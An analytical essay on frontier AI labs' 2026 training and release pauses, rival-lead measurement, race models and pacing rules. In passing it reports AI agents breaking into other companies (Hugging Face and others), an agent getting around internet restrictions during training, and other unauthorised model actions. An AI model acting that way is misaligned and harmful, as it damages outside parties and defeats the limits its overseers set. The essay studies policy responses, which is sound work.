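*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks. The company had decided that these models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", given how short the leads in this race are.

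By Amodei's figures, six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only an eighth to a quarter of the six-to-twelve-month lead he thinks American companies have over China. Anthropic may not have had a lead over OpenAI to give up. It was about 1.7 months behind on the ECI in September, and if that was still true in November, losing the full six weeks would have left it about three months behind. But Anthropic was ahead on the Intelligence Index in late November, so the delay may instead have used up part of a small lead.

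Anthropic has also indefinitely moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). More than 100 others are following, including several senior leaders. These moves could reduce Anthropic's lead by more than the six-week delay, because the employees may not return to capability work when pretraining starts.

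Some of the security work is specific enough to check. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company will extend the delay if Amodei isn't satisfied with the progress by January. He hasn't said what would satisfy him, or whether a rival's progress would affect the decision.

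Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests. The pause has no end date, and its scope is unclear because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. Anthropic can keep selling those models during the pause. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the company has accepted "costly delays" to commercial release and internal use.

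The third decision is the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve its successors. Safety research is exempt. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks even 14 days is enough to prevent the fastest form of self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its training ends. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

The wait currently reduces Anthropic's lead very little. If a new model made capability research 10 percent faster, using the old model for another 14 days would lose Anthropic a little over a day of progress. If the new model doubled the speed of research, Anthropic would lose a week. It would therefore lose the most lead under this rule when self-improvement is fastest, which is also when it would have the strongest competitive reason to drop the rule.

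### OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could relax its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The rule doesn't mention the size of OpenAI's lead, so OpenAI could weaken its safeguards in response to a careless release by a company far behind it, even if its lead was long enough for a delay.

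OpenAI published a new framework on 18 November 2026 that covers safety throughout a frontier model's life, according to InfoQ. The article doesn't say whether OpenAI kept the rule about rivals.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would raise the limit in stages, and each company would have to show it had reliable protection before moving to the next stage. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than create it at the cost of human control. Taken literally, this means OpenAI would give up any amount of its lead to preserve human control. But OpenAI also argues for common rules because more careful companies would otherwise lose to less careful ones, and it hasn't said what it would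 do if its rivals refused to accept such rules.

OpenAI has shown more by delaying some of its training. In July its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, in one of a series of incidents listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped for two weeks the training that prepares its newest models for deployment. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning for longer, until 28 August.

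In September an agent got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access during a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it has presumably resumed at least some of this work. But the release doesn't show when the pause ended or how much training the pause affected.

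OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in October. This was a serious step, but OpenAI soon had other new models. Artificial Analysis was already testing GPT-6.1 Sol in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within about two months of the planned release. If OpenAI used what it learned from the shelved model to build the next one, it lost sales but not all of its development time.

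Dearnaley estimates that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about six weeks in the autumn, roughly as long as Anthropic's delay. If he is right, the delays did not change the gap between the two companies, but both lost about six weeks to Google and Chinese developers.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google was releasing models quickly while Anthropic and OpenAI were announcing delays. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

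Google's run of releases doesn't show that it refuses to slow down. It could have finished training these models months before releasing them, and Anthropic also released new models while it was delaying pretraining. Google may also be less open about its precautions. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September, and only after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May. A company that took four months to disclose an incident might not announce a pause in training.

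In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's rule, which required a rival to release a high-risk system first. Google's condition gives it a reason to wait for others to adopt similar protocols even when it has a long lead.

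Rivals mattered less directly under Meta's 2025 framework. It required Meta to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophic outcomes and the company couldn't reduce the risk enough. If a competitor's public model already made the same outcome possible, Meta could argue that its own model added nothing unique, so falling behind could make it easier for Meta to continue under its own rules.

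Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. In August, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. A company can delay its own models while rejecting a common pace, so Meta may still be willing to give up some of its lead.

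Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei's September call to slow down. An endorsement doesn't commit xAI to a delay of any particular length.

### The delays compared

| 2026 | Company | What it held back | Length | Main loss | Stated or apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About 4 months | Sales | Hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks | Capability | Unauthorised actions by its models |
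| August | OpenAI | Training that prepares models for deployment | 2 weeks | Capability and sales | Safety measures after the Hugging Face attack |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Capability | Safety measures after the Hugging Face attack |
| By September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Not known | Sales | Safety and security concerns |
| From September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Not known | Capability | An agent got around internet restrictions |
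| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Sales | Unauthorised behaviour |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Capability | Higher standard of security and alignment |
| By November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until misuse filters improve | Sales | Inadequate misuse filters |
| From November | Anthropic | Use of new models in capability research | 14 days per model | Capability | To slow self-improvement |

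Adding up the delays in a company's rows would overstate how much lead it gave up, because the delays overlap and each affects only part of the company's work. For example, OpenAI's two August delays held up only some of its training runs.

### What a short pause reveals

A voluntary delay shows that a company was willing to give up at least that much time in the circumstances, but not how much more it would have given up. Outsiders could learn the limit if a company ended a delay early and admitted it did so because a competitor was catching up, but a company that had promised to put safety first would have a strong reason to give a different explanation.

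A six-week delay may set a company back by less than six weeks. On StanislavKrym's post, a commenter, Archimedes, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would naturally spend the next weeks on their later training. This is plausible, since by METR's dates Anthropic finished training its internal Model 4 in September or October. The computers reserved for pretraining could then do other useful work until January. If that work and the continuing smaller-scale research recovered a third of the lost time, the delay would set Anthropic back by four weeks.

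A delay can even help a company's finances in the short term. Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues, according to UA.News, that slower progress benefits AI companies because each new model costs more than the last, and investors can see a clearer path to profit if spending slows. The loss of revenue comes later, and according to Yahoo Finance, an extension beyond January might affect Anthropic's results in the second half of 2027.

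Pauses after incidents are particularly hard to interpret. OpenAI had strong reasons to stop in August and September regardless of its view of long-term risk. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits or government action, and engineers may have needed the time to make the systems usable. These pauses show that OpenAI would give up some lead to deal with a visible failure, but they are much weaker evidence that it would do so for a danger that hadn't yet caused harm.

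Anthropic's November delay is better evidence in this respect, because Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted it. Anthropic's policy also didn't require the delay unless the company believed that it had a clear lead. However, the timing was commercially convenient. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and its updated Fable and Mythos models in November, so it had new products to sell when it announced the delay of later ones.

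The same problem affects release delays, since a company may also hold back a model to save money or because a better one is nearly ready. OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, and its tests support that explanation. But GPT-6.2 Astra followed soon afterwards, so it is difficult to tell how much of its lead OpenAI gave up.

If a rival had released a clearly better model by January, an extension then would be better evidence of how much lead Anthropic would give up than the original six weeks, because Anthropic would be choosing to wait while knowing that it was falling behind. If it started pretraining on time, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met its safety standard or was unwilling to wait any longer.

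### Safety or marketing?

The newsletter Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic presented the same delay differently to two audiences. The company disclosed it to investors on 26 October as a risk of buying its shares, then announced it to the public after the listing as an example of safety leadership. The newsletter adds that everything Anthropic needed to sell that quarter came out on schedule.

The October disclosure also counts against the view that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity. In it, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", which could have discouraged them from buying the shares it was about to sell. Anthropic had also made the decision at least a month before the essay. It may have timed the public announcement for effect, but that doesn't mean it invented the delay.

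Other critics think the companies want regulation that protects them from competition. InfoQ quotes internet users who accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking government protection before they have to compete with Google, open-weight models and China. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get such regulation. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that companies usually shape regulation in their favor slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

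Some critics say the companies are giving up too little. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. By that standard, a six-week delay is far too short, even if it is sincere.

Amodei responds to the charge of marketing by saying that Anthropic's choices have repeatedly led it to give up revenue and parts of its commercial lead. thezvi finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see. The reassignment of senior staff is better evidence of sacrifice than the essay, because those people could otherwise have been improving the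 next model.

Employees might expose an entirely fake pause. Jacob Young, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, expects that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Outside evaluators could also compare the planned and actual start of pretraining if Anthropic showed them its schedules and computing records. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. However, thezvi says that AI companies haven't given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

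## Why do uncertain leads and different tolerances make an agreement to pace difficult?

Suppose company A is ahead of company B, and both sign an agreement that requires the leader to pause for half of its lead. They agree that A's best model is 0.58 doublings ahead on METR's time horizon, but not on how much time that represents. A uses METR's trend since 2024 and calculates a lead of 52 days. B uses the trend since 2019 and calculates 114 days. A then pauses for six weeks.

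| | By A's estimate | By B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead before the pause | 52 days | 114 days |
| Pause that A owes | 26 days | 57 days |
| A's lead after a six-week pause | 10 days | 72 days |
| Pause needed before B draws level | 52 days | 114 days |

A thinks it paused for 16 days more than it owed, while B thinks A ended its pause 15 days early. Both could be honest, since both trends come from METR. If A had paused for the 57 days B expected, it would have been five days behind by its own estimate.

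Splitting the difference would give a pause of about 42 days. But suppose B also refuses to slow down until it has caught up. After A's pause, B thinks it is still 72 days behind and continues at full speed. A thinks it has used up four fifths of its lead and wants B to slow down in return. To satisfy B, A would have to pause for 114 days, and by its own estimate it would then be 62 days behind. Better measurement would settle how long A would have to pause, but B would still refuse to slow down while it was behind.

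Real companies might not even agree on which of them is the leader. In early September 2026, OpenAI led Anthropic by 1.7 months on the ECI. Anthropic led on one edition of the Intelligence Index, and the two were level on the next. The same agreement would have required OpenAI, Anthropic or nobody to pause, depending on the index and edition. It would also have given each company a reason to keep its best model out of the tests.

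### What models of the race assume about leads

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) describes a race in which each team decides once how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus its safety level. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is also the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Enmity (*e*) measures how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds AI safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

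If two companies know each other's capabilities, a leader that is ahead by Δ can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, where *e* measures how hostile the companies are to each other. Above that level, the follower does better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. If the companies are fully hostile (*e* = 1), the leader can spend its whole lead on safety. If each values the other's safe success half as much as its own (*e* = 0.5), the leader's safety level can be twice its lead, because the follower would rather lose to a careful winner than win recklessly.

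In this model, disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about each other's positions. For two fully hostile teams whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities. A team that doesn't know its position is more careful because cutting safety may gain it nothing, while a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead.

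This result is a reason not to publish exact leads, but it applies to companies that have no agreement. In the model, no company can promise restraint or respond when a rival slows down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a race in which two companies can respond to each other's slowdowns, because each can change its speed at any time.

The model includes a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than the companies' top speed. When the more advanced company is above it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. This risk stays the same or grows as the company moves further above the threshold.

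In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile, a company that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then stops until either safety or the follower catches up. Once the companies are level and safety has caught up, both advance only as fast as safety does. The follower behaves exactly like company B, and the leader eventually gives up its whole lead so that its rival will then slow down too. But if safety is too far behind, the leader never stops.

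An outcome is stable if neither company gains by changing its strategy alone. Whether this arrangement is stable depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. Let *α* be how strongly a company's profit rises with its own capability, and *β* how strongly it falls as its rival's capability rises.

| Effective hazard | Range if *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5 | What is stable |
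|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing |

Between the limits, both companies would usually earn more by pacing from a level start, but a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing can earn less than if it had raced from the start. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, it earns 1.5 percent less. An agreement could do the most good in this range. It would only have to convince each company that the other will slow down once they are level, without forcing either to act against its interests. Above the upper limit, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, which supports Irving's view that great danger can make it rational for one company to stop alone.

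Hidden models make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that see each other's capabilities only after a fixed delay. When the hazard is between the two limits and never rises above the upper one, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Companies that fear disaster less need to see each other's internal models sooner. In the paper's equations, with the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, companies can tolerate a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

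### One company's restraint and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs competing for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes earlier. A disaster at any lab destroys the future profits of all three. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Labs that race get through the dangerous period after the Automated Coder in 18 months. If all three followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 4.1 percent.

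The prize explains most of the difference. At racing speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) by 0.083. Without the prize, a lab would accept that delay for a reduction of as little as 0.0075. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, while leaving it free to race, would only lower the chance of catastrophe to 53.6 percent.

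In Gan's model, if one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The industry then gets only part of the safety benefit, since a disaster at a rival would destroy the careful lab's profits too. The careful lab therefore accepts the disadvantages of delay for a benefit that its rivals can partly undo.

Gan set the strength of the competition for the prize so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to capability research, so the 18-month length of the race is an assumption. By Gan's equations, labs following the common rule and finishing in 69 months would use only about 0.06 percent of their computing power for that research. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up, which is less than a quarter of the 51 months the rule adds. American companies could therefore follow such a rule only if it also bound Chinese developers.

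### When companies can't measure the lead accurately

None of the main versions of these models includes errors in measuring the lead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams know a capability either exactly or not at all. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies may learn about a rival late, but the information is accurate. In Gan's model, labs never adjust their research shares in response to a measured lead.

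Errors would matter most to an agreement that relies on the threat of a renewed race. Fudenberg and Koh examine one such strategy, a grim trigger, in which both companies pace until either breaks the agreement, then race forever. If each company is tested every month, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly indicating that it cheated, the chance of a year without a false alarm is only 29 percent.

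The companies could ignore small violations, but then each could cheat by slightly less than the allowed margin. On the ECI, the margin would have to be large, because Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 was about five and a half months wide. With a margin large enough to prevent most false alarms, months of forbidden progress could go undetected. A temporary punishment would be safer than a grim trigger, because the companies could recover from a mistake, but it would also deter cheating less.

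### Waiting before new models do research

Amodei proposed three steps in September, none of which ties a company's obligations to the size of its lead. Frontier companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks coordinated pacing would give developers time while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. The companies could keep their relative positions if they all slowed equally. But the extra year or two he hopes for would probably require China to slow down as well.

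Altman and Musk both supported the proposal, but Musk seems to have understood it differently. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If xAI held back finished models while Anthropic delayed training, both could claim to be pacing the frontier, though only Anthropic would be giving up capability.

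Amodei's November proposals for legislation are more specific. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing. The most precise proposal is that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend this wait.

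Companies could apply this wait without measuring anyone's lead, but it would slow some of them more than others. In a 90-day wait, a company loses about eight days of progress if its new model makes research 10 percent faster, and 45 days if the model doubles the speed. Under identical rules, a leader that relies heavily on AI could lose more than five weeks of its lead over a less automated rival. Anthropic might be such a leader, since METR found that its progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

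A company could evade the wait by using the new model for capability research and calling it safety research. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what the exemption covers. A company might also release many small updates and claim that none of them advances the frontier. Regulators would need to define "new model" so that it covers a series of updates, perhaps based on the total improvement since the last model that completed the wait.

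### The AI Futures Project's rules

The AI Futures Project offers four rules, ordered from simplest to most ambitious. The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies could generate training data before the pause, and their human researchers could still make models cheaper to run during it. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

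The next rule would require a company to use, for example, 70 percent of its computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. Suppose a company uses 30,000 of its 100,000 chips for capability research, and a smaller rival uses 36,000 of its 60,000. Under the rule, the larger company would have 5,000 chips for this research and the smaller one 3,000, so the smaller company, which had been moving faster, would now move more slowly than its rival. A company with too few customers to use 70 percent of its chips might also have to cut its prices or leave chips idle.

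To prevent cheating, the AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. A company could meet part of its safety requirement by donating computing power to outside non-profits. Regulators would raise or lower the required shares according to capability tests, so a milder form of the measurement problem would remain. One of Epoch's revisions changed Claude Opus 5's score by 2.6 points although the model itself had not changed, so a regulator could tighten the rule because of a correction to the index.

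As an alternative to these shares, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. Like Amodei's wait, this rule slows a company most when AI speeds up its research most. The group sees that as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to have little effect. Two companies could therefore accept it even if they disagreed about how dangerous self-improvement is. The public would also usually get a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one.

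The most ambitious rule caps each company's risk. The government would combine the outside assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company. A cap of 1 percent a month would be very loose compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Unlike the other rules, the cap depends directly on the American lead over China, because the group suggests setting it at the lowest risk the United States can achieve without China's cooperation. If China sped up, the government could relax the cap. That would protect the American lead, but it would also let companies take more risk just as the race intensified.

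| Rule | Lead that someone must measure | Likely way to cheat | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses for half its lead | Over the next company | Hiding its best model | The leader |
| 60-to-90-day wait | None | Calling capability research safety work | The company that gains most from using new models |
| Nine-month age limit | None | The same | The same, but it loses more |
| Shares of computing power | None | Paying another firm to generate training data | A company with few customers and much research |
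| Risk cap | The American lead over China | Pressing assessors to report a low risk | A company that assessors consider dangerous |

The shares of computing power and the age limit look like the most practical basis for an agreement between American companies. They don't require the companies to agree on who is ahead, and inspectors can check them against records of chips and dates. The risk cap is closer to what an agreement is meant to achieve, but the companies would then dispute probabilities instead of how many months ahead the leader is.

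### Who checks

Evaluators inside a company can check whether it follows a limit on chips or model age without knowing anything about its rivals, which is a major advantage of rules that don't depend on leads. The evaluators still need to see which models employees use and what they use them for.

Written reports are a weaker check. thezvi doubts lawmakers could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic has already written a separate safety framework to comply with California's SB 53, but takes its own *Responsible Scaling Policy* more seriously. He wants independent audits but asks who would perform them and what would happen when a company failed one.

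The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The article also says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation. A rival deciding whether to slow down would have reason to want evaluators that Anthropic hadn't chosen, although these ties don't show that either evaluator would hide a violation.

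Checking China would be much harder. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and the threat of government penalties would be enough inside the United States. Between countries, it expects inspectors to need hardware such as taps on data centre networks, because a government could tamper with equipment or run undeclared chips. An international agreement could last for years or decades, but unused computing power would build up during that time. If the agreement then collapsed, the race could resume at a much faster pace than before.

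### Antitrust law and the White House accord

American competition law is an obstacle to any private agreement to pace. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see pacing as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. The law firm says existing exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection. It advises companies to involve the government and suggests Congress may need to create a new exemption. Directors would also have to consider their duties to shareholders.

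A rule based on leads would probably raise more legal problems than a limit on model age, because competitors would have to tell each other how far along their unreleased models were. A government regulator could collect that information without sharing it between companies. If the government imposed the rule, the companies wouldn't need a private agreement.

A company can delay its own model without an agreement, as Anthropic did in November, so antitrust law restricts this option least. But slowing down alone and hoping that other labs will follow is the method that works least well in Gan's model.

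Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Each company still gains as much from speeding up as before, so Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, though its audits could make the race safer. Amodei also sees some value in the accord because it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, which could later help enforce a limit on speed.

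### Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown two days after Amodei's September essay. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes his refusal to fear of losing ground to China. If so, he has almost no tolerance for giving up any of the American lead, and a larger estimate of that lead might not change his mind.

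Congress could act without waiting for the companies to agree. The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would depend on the danger, not on any company's lead. But in September the House of Representatives was about to leave Washington until after the midterm elections, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, said legislators couldn't rush AI laws.

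China's reaction was hostile as well. The state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei combines cooperation with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In the American view, those restrictions protect the lead that makes a slowdown possible, but China could see an agreement on these terms as a way to make that lead permanent.

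Chinese developers are in company B's position, but with a longer gap to close. If both countries slowed equally, China would stay six to twelve months behind by Amodei's estimate. If only the United States slowed, China could catch up before it had to give up anything, which no American president is likely to accept. A limit that applied only above a certain level of capability might suit both countries better. American companies would still lose their lead while they waited at that level for China to catch up, but both governments would consider that level safe.

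In a sign of some cooperation, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The AI Futures Project thinks China might slow down too if the United States did, because it wants AI to develop safely. The Chinese response to Amodei's essay is only weak evidence against this, because the essay proposed that the United States slow down while tightening its restrictions on China.

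### The case against an agreement

Critics on the right see pacing as a cartel. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies that can't afford to comply. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that large companies can influence common standards more easily than small ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation but objects to letting the industry set its own pace, particularly because he thinks Anthropic is winning the race.

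The cartel objection is strongest against rules that slow everyone equally, because these preserve the leader's position. A rule that makes only the leader pause would weaken that position, but it requires someone to measure the lead, while equal rules are easier to check. Exempting small developers would answer part of the objection, but any exempt company that approached the frontier would become the nearest rival not bound by the slowdown. Amodei largely agrees with Karpf about self-regulation. He says no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution, and he wants a law that covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

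A government could also abuse its power over the pace of AI. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. The AI Futures Project accepts part of this criticism. A hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on computing power would apply to every company equally. Corruption would also be easier to detect with such a limit, since a company either keeps to it or doesn't. This is a good reason to begin with simple rules, even if a risk cap would work better under an honest government.

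The Blaze questions the warnings, pointing to OpenAI's decision in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, to withhold the full version of GPT-2 because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. The model now looks primitive. This is a fair reason to distrust predictions based only on a model's potential, but the argument for pacing in 2026 also rests on past events, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

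Homeland Security News Wire doubts that commercial rivals can restrain themselves. It contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for new DNA technologies, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly answers this doubt. Its two companies care only about profit, but they still slow down when the danger is great enough, because a disaster would ruin both. Boeing's failure, by contrast, mostly hurt Boeing, its customers and their passengers, so Airbus had much less reason to hold back for its own sake.

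Other critics think an agreement to pace would do too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently, says humans must not build AI too powerful for them to control. If he is right, companies that agreed to pace would still be working toward AI they should never build.

Amodei opposes a full pause, and thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If he would, his objection is mainly about losing the lead, and a reliable agreement with China could resolve it. If he wouldn't, he and the supporters of a ban disagree about whether companies can build advanced AI safely, and measuring anyone's lead wouldn't settle that disagreement.
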